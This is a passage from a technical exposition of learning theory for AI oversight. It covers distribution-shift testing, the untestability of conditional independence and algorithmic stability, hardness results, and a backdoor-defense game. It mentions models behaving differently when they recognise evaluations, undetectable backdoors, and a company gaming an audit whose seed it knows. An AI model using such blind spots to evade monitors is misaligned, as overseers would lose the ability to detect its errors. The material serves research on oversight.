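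Other thresholds are harder to handle because a filter may forward almost no Gaussian letters. Every training letter may then have the verdict "simple", so the learner cannot tell which features make a letter difficult. If the new letters have more extreme features, many may be difficult. The learner therefore checks the moments of the new letters up to a degree of order log(1/ε). If these match the Gaussian values, extreme letters are rare in every direction, and a filter that forwards nothing is still correct on nearly all the new letters.

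If λ may be above 0, the learner compares more moments and fits a polynomial to the old labels, much as in testable learning. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same in both years when the moments match. The resulting error is at most 32λ + ε, or 32% plus ε when λ = 1%.

Klivans and colleagues prove that, for the classes of convex sets and monotone functions, the number of samples any such method needs grows exponentially with the number of features, even if λ = 0.

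### Localized discrepancy

The classical discrepancy covers every pair of rules in the class, although the office will use only one filter. If twice as many letters mention boats this year, the keywords "boat" and "horse" will disagree more often, which may raise the discrepancy. But if "boat" was wrong on 40% of last year's letters, it is not a serious alternative to the office's filter, unless the correct verdicts have also changed.

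Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore define a localized discrepancy. It depends on the learned rule h and on a neighbourhood N(h), a set of rules that might be the right one given that the learner chose h:

max over f in N(h) of [P_new(h ≠ f) − P_old(h ≠ f)].

If this is at most ε and the neighbourhood contains f*, the proof of the classical bound still works, and the error on new inputs is at most err_old(h) + λ + ε. A small neighbourhood makes the test easier, but the learner must then reliably get close to the right rule.

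One of their tests allows the whole class as the neighbourhood and uses Chow parameters. A Chow parameter is the average of the rule's output, coded as 1 or −1, times some product of features. The tester computes these averages on the new letters for all products up to a certain degree, and rejects if any differs too much from its value on the training distribution. It needs the filter's outputs but no verdicts from the expert.

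In the keyword example, the product of the "pension" filter's output and the "abroad" feature is 1 where the two agree and −1 where they disagree. This product averaged 1 last year but averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 this year, so the tester rejects.

For more complicated rules, the proof uses sandwiching polynomials. The rate at which h and f disagree equals ½ − ½·E[h·f], where E denotes the average. If f lies between two polynomials p_low and p_up, then

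E[h·f] ≥ E[h·p_up] − E[p_up − p_low].

The first term on the right is a weighted sum of Chow parameters, and the second is a weighted sum of moments. If both sets of averages match the training distribution, h cannot disagree with f much more often on the new letters than on the old ones. This holds for every f in the class, so the test can be run without knowing which f is right.

The resulting error is at most λ + opt + O(ε), where opt is the value for last year's letters. Since opt is at most λ, a λ of 1% gives a bound of 2% plus O(ε), instead of 32%.

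Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give a much faster test for rules that combine k halfspaces and output yes only if all of them do. It checks that few new letters lie close to the learned rule's boundary and that extreme values are rare. The test runs in time polynomial in n, k and 1/ε, and it accepts many harmless shifts, including to inputs with several clusters or heavy tails. Training and testing are separate steps, so a company could train the rule and an overseer with far less computing power could test it. However, training takes time exponential in k⁵/ε, and the guarantee holds only if there is almost no noise. For three halfspaces and ε = 0.1, λ may be at most about one in ten trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms.

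### Neural networks

Until 2025 these results covered only rules with yes-or-no outputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends them to networks that output a number, such as how many hours it will take to answer a letter. For these networks, the error is the square root of the average squared difference between the output and the correct number, and the bound is again λ + opt + ε.

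The fastest algorithms assume that the training inputs are bounded and hypercontractive, roughly meaning that rare inputs do not dominate the averages of polynomials. Without this condition, the tests might reject even when nothing has shifted. Slower algorithms allow unbounded training inputs if extreme values are rare enough. Unlike the algorithms for halfspaces, neither kind needs the inputs to be well spread out, because the output of this kind of network changes gradually instead of jumping at a boundary.

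The networks must have bounded weights, and the correct numbers must not be too extreme in either year. Unlabelled inputs cannot confirm the second condition, because it concerns deployment labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some such condition is necessary. When errors are squared, a few enormous ones can dominate the average even if they are too rare to appear in a sample.

In the table, n is the number of features, k is the number of units in the hidden layer, and M is a limit on the size of the labels.

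| Rules | Training inputs | Running time | Bound on new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with threshold zero | Log-concave | Polynomial in n and 1/ε | O(λ) + ε |
| All halfspaces, if λ = 0 | Gaussian | n^O(log(1/ε)) | ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or uniform on yes-or-no features | n^Õ(1/ε²) | λ + opt + O(ε) |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded and hypercontractive | Polynomial in n, M and 1/ε | λ + opt + ε |
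| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | n^poly(k·log(M/ε)) | λ + opt + ε |

The results also cover deeper networks, but with much longer running times. For bounded inputs and general activation functions, the running time for a network of depth t contains the factor 2^Õ(k√k·2^(t−1)/ε). With ten units in the first hidden layer, depth 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 1,265, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nobody could run an algorithm that slow, even though this network is vastly smaller than a language model.

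### Tolerating small shifts and setting single letters aside

A tester that compares moments may reject because of a few letters. If one letter in 100,000 mentions a sum 30 standard deviations above the mean, the average of x⁴ rises from the Gaussian value of 3 to about 11, although the total variation distance is only 0.001%.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives learners that accept any shift up to a total variation distance of order ε. The algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is much larger on the new letters than on the training distribution. If it finds one, it discards the letters on which the square exceeds a cut-off, chosen so that most of those letters are outliers. It repeats this until no such polynomial is left, and rejects only if it has discarded too many letters. For halfspaces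 with Gaussian inputs, the running time is still n^Õ(1/ε²).

The office may also prefer not to reject a whole year's letters because some are doubtful. In PQ learning, the learner outputs a rule and a selector that sets aside individual inputs. At most a fraction ε of the new letters may both pass the selector and get a wrong answer, and the selector may set aside at most a fraction ε of letters from the training distribution. The fraction of new letters it sets aside is therefore at most ε plus the total variation distance between the training and new distributions. In the keyword example, the office would send the disputed 20% to the expert and use the filter for the rest.

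For halfspaces with a threshold of zero and λ = 0, the selector sets aside the disagreement region, so the office can build it before any new letters arrive. For richer classes, Goel and colleagues give the first algorithms that run in time polynomial in n for a fixed ε. If λ is above 0, there is a trade-off between errors and rejections. At best, both rates are of order √λ, so a λ of 1% may mean that the filter errs on around 10% of letters and sets aside another 10%.

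### The need for new labels

If λ is small, an overseer can therefore certify, without new labels, that a shift in the inputs does little harm to a rule from a particular class. Unlabelled inputs are not enough to certify that λ is small, because the relation between inputs and correct labels can change while the inputs look exactly as they did before.

A monitor may apply a halfspace to an AI system's internal values. After the company updates the system, the overseer can test whether those values have shifted in a way that affects halfspace rules. But which values accompany bad outputs may also change, either because of the update or because the model recognises evaluations and behaves differently in them. Somebody has to label outputs of the updated system to detect this change.

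A few labels can be enough to test whether the filter works on new letters. If exactly one of the two keywords is right, the expert can find out which by reading a single letter on which they disagree. Without that assumption, she can label 300 random letters from this year and bound the filter's error directly, as in the original audit. The same labels also limit λ, which is at most the filter's old error plus its new error, but she no longer needs λ because she has already measured the error it was meant to bound.

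New labels can also improve the filter. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested this on the real task of judging whether texts express positive or negative opinions. Combining many old labels with a few new ones, suitably weighted, worked better than using either kind alone or weighting every example equally. The results described here on testable learning with distribution shift are theorems, and they do not show how often such a tester would accept real letters.

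## Assumptions that samples cannot test

Covariate shift is the assumption that each letter's correct verdict stays the same from year to year. If hardly any two letters are identical, the assumption can't be tested, no matter how many letters from both years the expert labels. The proof is short, and variants of it apply to several other assumptions behind oversight guarantees.

### A hidden list

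A simpler question, whether the expert's verdicts are partly random, shows how the proof works. If they are, she might call the same letter simple on Monday and difficult on Tuesday. The office wants a test that detects this randomness and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time if an exact rule determines every verdict.

Suppose the office draws its m letters at random, with replacement, from a stored list of M letters and their verdicts, which were themselves drawn from the true source, P. If no two letters on the list are identical, each has exactly one verdict, so an exact rule determines every verdict on the list. The alarm may therefore go off for at most 5% of samples from the list.

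But unless the office draws some entry twice, its sample looks just like m fresh letters from P. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls this the sample-resample construction and shows that the total variation distance between the two samples is at most m(m − 1)/(2M), where M is the length of the list. For 1,000 letters, that is 5% with a list of 10 million and 0.05% with a list of a billion. The list exists only in the proof, so we can make it long enough to bring the distance as close to zero as we like. The alarm therefore goes off at most 5% of the time for letters from P as well, however random the verdicts are. This makes it no better than an alarm that ignores the letters and goes off at random 5% of the time.

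The test is useless because its false-alarm rate must hold for every source that obeys an exact rule, including sources that take their letters from a list. This is true even if nobody believes that the observed letters come from a list. An overseer can exclude such sources by assuming more about where the letters come from, but then she has to justify that assumption.

### Whether verdicts depend on the year

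Two quantities X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if learning Y does not change the probabilities of X for someone who already knows Z. Covariate shift has this form, with X as the verdict, Y as the year and Z as everything recorded about the letter. So do other assumptions about AI systems, such as the assumption that a model's answer does not depend on the sender's nationality once the content of the letter is given.

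*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that conditional independence is untestable when Z is continuous. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time. The hidden list gives a quick proof. On a list without repeated letters, each letter determines both its verdict and its year, so once the letter is known, the year adds no information about the verdict. The assumption therefore holds for the list, and samples from the list look like samples from P, even if a court ruling has changed half the verdicts.

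Shah and Peters also answer the objection that real data do not come from lists. Their theorem holds even if the limit on false alarms applies only to distributions with a density and bounded values, which rules lists out. In such distributions, the fine detail of Z can carry the same information as a list. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example with a Gaussian variable C. A and B are each the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent Gaussian noise. The correlation between A and B is 0.89, and C seems unrelated to either. Yet A and B are conditionally independent given C, because the digit is all they share.

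Fine detail can also hide a dependence of the correct verdicts on the year. Suppose the difficult letters last year were those with an even number of characters, and this year they are those with an odd number. The correct verdict on every letter has changed, but the verdicts look like coin tosses in both years to someone who doesn't think of counting characters. There are endless such details, so samples cannot certify covariate shift in this case either. A reversal this widespread can stay hidden only if the verdicts look random. It would be visible if one simple rule matched nearly all the verdicts in both years.

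Tolerating small deviations, the remedy for identity testing, does not help here, because Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every conditionally independent one. Anyone who knows what is on a single list can easily tell it from P, but the tester doesn't know, and averaged over all possible lists, the samples look like samples from P.

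The theorem also limits existing tests. At any sample size, a test's chance of detecting a given dependence is no greater than its worst false-alarm rate. If a test detects the effect of a court ruling 90% of the time with 10,000 letters, it also raises a false alarm about 90% of the time or more on some sources with no such effect.

### Guarantees that hold eventually

Most practical tests have only pointwise validity, which is weaker than what Shah and Peters require. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5% or below as the sample grows, but the sample size needed may differ between distributions. When the variance is known only to be finite, the ordinary t-test for a zero mean has only pointwise validity, but it still detects every nonzero mean given enough data. Researchers did not know whether a test of conditional independence could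 do the same. Two papers had claimed that one could, but their proofs were wrong.

Sutherland (September 2026) settled the question in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*. For any test with pointwise validity at 5%, and any margin ε, there is a dependent distribution that the test detects at most 5% + ε of the time in the long run. The proof combines infinitely many diluted pieces into one conditionally independent distribution. Each piece closely imitates a dependent distribution. Replacing one piece with the distribution it imitates makes the whole dependent but barely changes how often the test rejects independence.

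The "not quite" in the title refers to a positive result. Sutherland defines a measure of dependence Δ between 0 and 1, which is 0 exactly when conditional independence holds, and an estimate of Δ that converges to the true value for every distribution. The test then rejects at random with probability

0.05 + 0.95 · min(1, Δ/δ),

where the estimate stands in for Δ and δ is a threshold the user picks. If δ = 0.1 and the true Δ is 0.02, the long-run rejection rate is 24%. If Δ is 0.1 or more, it is 100%. So this test does better than chance against every dependence, which Shah and Peters rule out for uniformly valid tests. Lowering the threshold towards zero as the data accumulate would detect every dependence eventually, but then for some conditionally independent distribution the false-alarm rate keeps returning to nearly 100%.

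This is a small gain for an overseer, because she has a fixed number of letters and cannot tell from pointwise validity whether that number is enough for her source.

### What makes conditional independence testable

The problem disappears if Z takes only a few values. For example, if the office records only the topic of each letter, it can shuffle the years among letters on the same topic. This removes any link between year and verdict within a topic and leaves everything else unchanged. If the link in the real data is stronger than in 95% of the shuffled versions, the office rejects the assumption that year and verdict are unrelated within a topic. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this test has a valid false-alarm rate for any distribution.

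The shuffling requires letters that share a value of Z. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues ask the reader to show that any valid test's power is at most 5% plus the probability that some value of Z repeats in the sample. If Z consists of 100 yes-or-no features and all combinations are equally common, the probability of a repeat among a million letters is below one in a quintillion. The power of any valid test is therefore at most negligibly above 5%, even though the features are discrete.

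The office decides what to record, so it does not have to test whether Z is discrete. But recording only the topic of each letter changes the assumption it tests. Verdicts on letters about the same topic may depend on the year even if verdicts on identical letters don't, for example because more of this year's pension letters mention a foreign country.

A second option is to assume smoothness, meaning that letters with similar features have similar probabilities of each verdict. The office can then sort letters into narrow bins and shuffle within each bin. Suppose the Hellinger distance (related to total variation distance) between two letters' verdict distributions is at most L times the distance between their features. With n letters and bins of width h, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + L·h·√(2n).

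For 10,000 letters, L = 1 and one extra percentage point of false alarms, a single feature on a scale from 0 to 1 must be divided into about 14,000 bins. If the letters are spread evenly, about 3,500 pairs share a bin and can be shuffled. With two features there are 200 million bins, and probably no two letters share one.

Data can refute smoothness for a given L, for instance if all verdicts flip at 500 euros. But they cannot certify it when verdicts are partly random, again because of the hidden list. On a long list, near neighbours often have different verdicts, so the list is far from smooth, but samples from it look like those from a smooth source.

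The third option is to know the distribution of X given Z, or of Y given Z. The tester can then redraw X or Y from that distribution for every letter and see whether the real data stand out from the redrawn versions. He and colleagues prove that knowing certain conditional averages exactly is enough for a valid test that eventually detects every dependence. They trace many false alarms in practice to errors in estimating these averages, because such errors can look like dependence.

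Shah and Peters' own test also relies on estimates. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The overseer cannot confirm that condition from fresh letters, because either a poor regression or randomness in the outcome can make a prediction wrong. In the example with the thirtieth digit, a regression that misses the digit leaves errors that look like pure noise.

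An overseer can sometimes set a conditional distribution by design instead of testing it. For example, to test whether the quality of answers depends on which of two model versions wrote them, the office can toss a coin for each letter to choose the version. The distribution of versions given the letter is then 50/50. This method works only for variables the office can assign, which excludes the year in which a letter arrives.

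### Algorithmic stability

Some bounds on a trained model's error do not require a separate test set. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, explain that these bounds are attractive when labels are scarce because every labelled example can be used for training. The bounds assume algorithmic stability, which means that removing one training example hardly changes the fitted model. Formally, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable for training sets of size n if, with probability at least 1 − δ, removing one example changes the prediction for a new input by at most ε.

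For simple methods, this can be proved. For example, removing one training example from a nearest-neighbour method only affects predictions for inputs close to it. Most modern training procedures are too complicated for such proofs, so Kim and Barber ask what a black-box test can establish. Such a test can run the training procedure on any data, including invented data, and examine the results, but it cannot inspect the code. The simplest version splits the data into separate training sets, trains on each with and without its last example, and counts how often the prediction for a new input changes by more than ε.

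Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, prove that even the best black-box test can do little with limited data or computing power. Let δ* be the true probability of a large change. If the test wrongly certifies an algorithm at most 5% of the time, it correctly certifies a good one with probability at most

0.05 · ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^k.

Here k is roughly the number of training sets of size n that the data can be split into, or the number of training runs the tester can carry out, whichever is smaller.

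Suppose the office trains its filter on 1,000 letters, has 10,000 in all, and wants to certify that large changes happen at most 5% of the time. Then k = 10, and even if large changes never happen, the test certifies the algorithm with probability at most about 8%. This limit reaches 100% only when k is at least 59. If a company can afford to train a large model only once, k is 1 and the limit is 5.3%, however much data it has.

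The formula can be explained by adding a hidden trigger to an algorithm whose predictions never change much. The altered algorithm's predictions change wildly whenever the training set contains a letter of one special kind, and the source is altered so that about one letter in 19,500 is of that kind. Slightly more than 5% of training sets then contain a trigger, so the altered algorithm must fail the test at least 95% of the time. But the tester's 10,000 letters contain no trigger with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and in that case she sees exactly what she would have seen without the alterations. If she certifies the original algorithm with probability p, she therefore certifies the altered one with probability at least 0.6·p. That probability may not exceed 5%, so p is at most about 8%.

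The tester can invent letters to try to hit the trigger. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 2^100 kinds of letter, so she will almost certainly miss it. Luo and Barber conclude that, with limited data, exhaustive search is essentially the only method of certifying algorithmic stability that works for every algorithm. If there are only a few kinds of letter, scarce data no longer limits the test, but the number of training runs still does.

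Access to the code is a more practical remedy. An overseer who can read the code may find that it uses a method already proven to be algorithmically stable, such as ridge regression. She can also require the company to average many models trained on random subsamples, which guarantees stability by construction but may use the data less efficiently. In both cases she no longer has to infer stability from the algorithm's behaviour, though she must check that the company runs the code it showed her.

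### One model or the method that made it

The tax office's first audit covered one fixed model. If the office trains a new filter every month, it might prefer to certify the training method once and trust every filter the method produces. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that certifying a training method is much harder than auditing one fixed model.

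The error of a fitted model is the probability that it is wrong on a new input. The error of a training method is the average of that probability over all the training sets the method might have received. People often measure the error of one fitted model but report it as a result about the method, for instance when they test a single logistic regression model and say that logistic regression works well on a problem.

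The office again has 10,000 labelled letters, and its training method turns any 1,000 letters into a perfect filter. It trains one filter and checks it on the other 9,000 letters. It finds no errors, so by the rule of three it can be 95% confident that this filter errs on at most 0.033% of letters. The office also wants to certify that the method's error is below 5%, a limit 150 times as high. Luo and Barber's theorem implies that no black-box test with a 5% chance of wrong certification will certify the method more than about 8% of the time.

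The 9,000 letters provide 9,000 observations of the filter but only one observation of the method that produced it. A method that produces a perfect filter from 90% of training sets and an always-wrong one from the rest has an average error of 10%, but a single run will probably not reveal this. Even if the office trained on ten separate sets of 1,000, there would be a 35% chance that all ten filters were perfect. Training on overlapping sets requires no extra labels, but in the worst case it adds almost no information, because the failures may depend on rare letters unlike any of the 10,000.

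Luo and Barber also show that a very simple test is close to the best possible. It splits the data into batches of n + 1 letters, trains on n letters from each batch, checks the result on the remaining one, and counts the errors. Cross-validation reuses data by training on many overlapping parts of it, and may well give a good estimate in practice. But no black-box method can turn that estimate into a certificate much stronger than the simple test's.

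In one example, each of two labels applies to half of all cases, a perfect rule exists, and the overseer has only n + 1 cases. She wants to certify only that a method trained on n cases beats coin tossing. If the permitted chance of wrong certification is 5%, the simple test succeeds at most 10% of the time, and no other black-box test can do noticeably better. If the loss from an error has no upper limit, every valid test is useless however much data there is, because a single kind of training set, too rare to turn up, could lead to a loss large enough to dominate the average.

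Luo and Barber find that assuming algorithmic stability, which means that similar training sets give similar models, helps only in an extreme form. If removing one of 1,000 training examples may change the outcome on a new letter with probability as high as 0.2%, the test's power is as limited as it is without the assumption. If the probability is at most five in a million, one model's error is on average within a percentage point of the method's, so the office can audit a single model. But the office would need about 600,000 training runs to certify that bound with a black-box test.

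The office is better off auditing every new filter. As in the first audit, 300 clean letters per filter are enough for a 1% bound. Buhl and colleagues' safety case for debate cannot use this option in the same form, because it relies on training the system continually while it is in use. An audit of one version provides little evidence about later versions unless we also assume something about the training method.

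### Exponential costs for tester-learners

The hidden list also explains why some classes of rules have good learners but no good tester-learners. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove this gap for two classes of rules over n features. A convex-set rule answers yes inside a convex region, and its inputs are assumed to be Gaussian. Monotone rules use yes-or-no features, and their inputs are assumed to be uniform. For both classes, known learners that rely on the assumption take roughly 2^√n time at a fixed tolerance, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Every tester-learner takes 2^Ω(n) time, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to n.

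For monotone rules, a bound of this kind follows from a list of random letters with random verdicts. Suppose there are 100 features. The probability that one random letter has all the features of another is (3/4)^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion. So on a list of 10 billion letters, fewer than 1% have all the features of another letter on the list. On the rest, a monotone rule can match any verdicts by forwarding a letter exactly when it has all the features of some listed letter marked difficult. Opt is therefore below 1%, even though the verdicts are random.

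A tester-learner that draws 30,000 letters from this list will probably draw no repeats. Its sample looks like uniform letters with random verdicts, and completeness requires it to accept such a sample. It must then output a rule with error at most opt + ε. But its sample contains only 30,000 of the 10 billion verdicts, and the others are independent coin tosses, so the rule will err on about half the list. This means no tester-learner can work with 30,000 letters. For 200 features, the same calculation rules out 50 billion letters. For n features, the number ruled out grows like (4/3)^(n/2), or about 2^(0.2n).

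For convex sets, the list consists of points drawn from a Gaussian. In many dimensions these points all lie at about the same distance from the centre and in very different directions, so even on an exponentially long list no point is in the convex hull of the others. A convex region can therefore include any chosen subset and leave out the rest, and the argument continues as before. The argument does not apply to halfspaces because they cannot match random verdicts on a long list.

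The obstacle is therefore sample size. A faster computer would not help, because the letters do not contain the needed information. A learner that relies on the assumption without testing it avoids the problem only because its guarantee does not cover lists.

Replacing the uniform distribution with a slightly weaker assumption also does not help. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan consider inputs that are extremely close to a distribution in which any n^0.99 of the features (about 95 out of 100) behave like independent coin tosses. Agnostic learning of monotone rules still takes time 2^Ω(n) under this assumption. Checking the assumption takes only about 2^(n^0.99) time, so a faster learner that relied on it could be combined with the check to give a tester-learner that the lower bound rules out.

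The office can make testing feasible by choosing a smaller class of rules, such as those that use at most three features. This choice needs no test, because the office controls which rules it considers. The best rule in the smaller class may be worse than the best in the larger one, but the office can use labelled letters to measure how well the learned rule performs.

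## Assumptions that samples could test but computation cannot

For halfspaces, unlike convex sets and monotone rules, a moderate number of letters contains the information a tester needs, but no known method extracts it in reasonable time.

Suppose the office records 1,000 numerical features of each letter. It wants to test whether any halfspace forwards a different share of the office's letters than of letters drawn from a standard Gaussian, with a tolerance of ε = 0.1 in fooling distance. Halfspaces on 1,000 features have VC dimension 1,001, so about 100,000 letters are enough, ignoring constants.

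The office would then have to compare the two shares for every halfspace, and halfspaces can divide 100,000 letters in about 10^2,430 ways. The known moment-based algorithms take n^Õ(1/ε²) steps, which is 1,000^100, or 10^300, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A computer running 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps.

### A hidden direction

Much of the evidence that no fast algorithm exists comes from the hidden-direction problem, also called non-Gaussian component analysis. A tester must decide whether samples come from a standard Gaussian or from a distribution that is Gaussian in every direction except one unknown direction. That direction corresponds to a weighted sum of the features, which follows another distribution A whose first m moments match the Gaussian's.

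For example, let the sum be 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its first five moments are 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0, the same as a standard Gaussian's, but its sixth is 9 instead of 15. A halfspace that forwards letters whose sum is at least 0 forwards 5/6 of them, but would forward only half if the sum were Gaussian.

Someone who knows the weights can see the difference in a handful of letters, but anyone else has to search for the weights. In 1,000 dimensions, a randomly guessed direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with the true one. The sixth moment along the guess is 15 − 6·cos⁶, which is about six billionths below 15. The office would need more than 10^20 letters to distinguish that difference from chance variation.

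With 37 suitable values instead of three, the first 73 moments match, and some halfspace still forwards 60% of the letters instead of 50%. The office's test would have to reject this source, whatever the hidden direction is. In *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) note that under mild conditions, a number of samples proportional to n is enough to detect a hidden direction. A tester can try a fine grid of directions one by one, but this takes 2^O(n) time.

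### What the lower bounds rule out

A statistical-query algorithm receives only averages of functions it chooses, not individual samples, and an adversary may shift each average by about as much as random sampling would (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026, *High-Dimensional Statistics*). Moment tests can work this way. In the hidden-direction problem, the average of any one function is almost the same as under the Gaussian for nearly all possible directions. The adversary can therefore return the Gaussian average every time, and each query rules out very few directions.

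Earlier proofs of this did not cover a sum that takes only a few values. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) proves nearly optimal bounds that require only matching moments. Efficient algorithms of this kind need about n^(m/2) samples. For n = 1,000 and m = 73, that is around 10^109 letters, but this figure only indicates the scale because the theorem concerns growing n. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan cite a related bound of n^Ω(1/ε²) statistical queries for agnostic learning of halfspaces, which holds even if the learner may assume Gaussian inputs.

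Other kinds of algorithm face similar limits. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) shows this for methods that search for algebraic proofs, as the universal tester-learner for halfspaces does. Diakonikolas and colleagues show it for tests that compare a low-degree polynomial of all the data with a threshold.

These results depend on no unproved conjecture, but each applies to only one kind of algorithm. A proof against all efficient algorithms would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, because anyone who guesses the hidden direction can quickly check the guess. Some results that rely on a conjecture cover all efficient algorithms. They show that a fast method for a statistical problem would also solve a problem widely believed to be hard, such as finding a group of mutually connected points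 planted in a random network.

The restricted models sometimes make a problem look harder than it is. Maleki and colleagues give the example of recovering a signal from noisy four-way tables with p entries per side. If the tables are symmetric, efficient statistical-query algorithms need about p³ of them, while a known fast method needs only about p². For p = 1,000, that is a billion tables rather than a million. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) gives a fast algorithm outside the statistical-query model that finds the hidden direction in cases like the three-valued example, provided the values are exact or very nearly exact. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that for some choices of A, polynomial threshold tests need only about n^(m/4) samples. The gap for halfspaces is therefore well supported but not proved.

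An office that only wants a good filter can avoid the gap by using the polynomial-time tester-learner of Gollakota and colleagues and accepting an error of up to a constant times opt, plus ε. This does not help the office test fooling distance, because that requires distinguishing an opt of 0.45 from 0.5.

### Sources that pass every efficient test

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that expands a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a uniformly random one. Suppose a generator turns 200-bit seeds into 1,000-bit strings. It can produce at most 2^200 of the 2^1,000 possible strings, so its total variation distance from uniform is almost 1. A tester who knows the program needs only one string to detect this, because a truly random string is a possible output with probability at most 2^−800. But to check whether the string is a possible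 output, she may have to try all 2^200 (about 10^60) seeds, which would take too long. In the hidden-list example, by contrast, the sample didn't contain the information she needed.

Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. For some weaker classes of tests, researchers have built generators without any unproven assumption. Diakonikolas and colleagues adapt methods from that work, because a hidden-direction source, like a generator's output, has to pass every test in a class, in this case the polynomial threshold tests.

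An efficient tester that accepts uniform inputs must also accept a pseudorandom generator's output. So it can certify at most that no efficient procedure can tell the inputs from uniform ones. This is enough for a guarantee about error rates if running the model and checking its answers are both efficient. If the model erred noticeably more often on one source than on the other, counting its errors would efficiently tell them apart.

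The auditor of the tax office already relies on this if she chooses her 300 letters with an ordinary computer's random number generator. Suppose the model mishandles 1% of the archive. A truly random draw would contain none of the mishandled letters 4.9% of the time. Anyone with a list of those letters can quickly check whether a given draw misses them all, so a good generator cannot miss them much more often than that. But the company must not know the seed when it prepares the answers, or it could make sure only those 300 are right.

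When correct answers are too hard to check, a model can be accurate on one input distribution and fail on another that no efficient test can distinguish from it. Suppose a model must say whether the generator could have produced each string. A model that always answers "no" is right on almost every uniform string and wrong on every string from the generator. If the inputs switched from uniform strings to the generator's, no efficient test of the inputs would warn the overseer. AI debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check directly, so a test of whether its inputs have changed may miss changes that matter.

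UK AISI suggests defining honesty in similar terms. Its first guess at a definition requires that small circuits do at most O(ε) better than chance at distinguishing a model's correct runs from its incorrect ones. The model could still be wrong, but its errors would have no pattern that a small circuit could use. The hope is that debate could then return a model's best guess on questions it cannot answer with certainty.

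### Queries and the cost of testing

Asking for labels can make learning much faster when the input distribution is known. For example, if inputs are uniform and the rule depends on only k of n yes-or-no features, learning with label queries takes time polynomial in n, multiplied by 2^O(k). Without label queries, statistical-query algorithms take n^Ω(k) time. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, ignoring constants in the exponents, the 2^O(k) factor is about 1,000 and n^Ω(k) is 10^30.

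Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove that membership queries lose most of this advantage if the learner must also test its assumption about the inputs. If a tester-learner with queries runs in time t, an ordinary agnostic learner without queries can learn the same class under the same distribution in time polynomial in t.

Their proof uses the tester-learner to decide whether the expert's verdicts follow some rule in the class or are coin tosses. In the simplest case, the letters are uniform, each rule forwards half of them, and the procedure is as follows:

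1. Invent an expert who tosses a coin for each letter and remembers the result.
2. Keep only the letters on which the real verdict agrees with the invented one.
3. Run the tester-learner on some of these letters, and answer its queries with the invented verdicts.
4. Conclude that the real verdicts follow a rule if the tester-learner rejects, or if its output predicts the invented verdicts well on the remaining kept letters. Otherwise conclude that they are coin tosses.

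If the real verdicts are coin tosses, each letter is kept with probability one half, whatever it contains. The kept letters are still uniform, so the tester-learner must accept, and its rule is wrong on about half of the remaining letters. If the real verdicts follow a rule in the class, that rule matches the invented expert on every kept letter, so opt is 0. The kept letters are no longer uniform, so the tester-learner may reject, but if it accepts, its rule must be nearly perfect. The procedure reaches the right conclusion in both cases without querying the real expert. A version that tolerates some wrong verdicts yields an agnostic learner by an earlier theorem.

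For rules that depend on k features, a tester-learner with queries needs n^Ω(k) time if learning sparse parities with noise also takes that long. In that problem, each label indicates whether an odd number of k unknown features are "yes", but some labels are wrong. Lange and Qiao also prove a version of this lower bound without the hardness assumption for learners that use queries only to estimate averages, as many known learners do.

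The theorem is compatible with the proper learners of Bun and colleagues, which use queries but run no faster than agnostic learning.

For monotone rules, tester-learners without queries are much slower than agnostic learners. The theorem leaves open whether queries could make a tester-learner nearly as fast as an agnostic learner, but Lange and Qiao conjecture that they cannot.

### Which classes of functions can be defended

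Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trained network can contain hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs and that no efficient inspection of the network would reveal. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a more modest task, which is to recognise such an input when it arrives. They describe it as a game over a class of functions:

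1. An attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f from the class.
2. Chance draws an input from that distribution, the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. She sees the function's full description and can draw further inputs.

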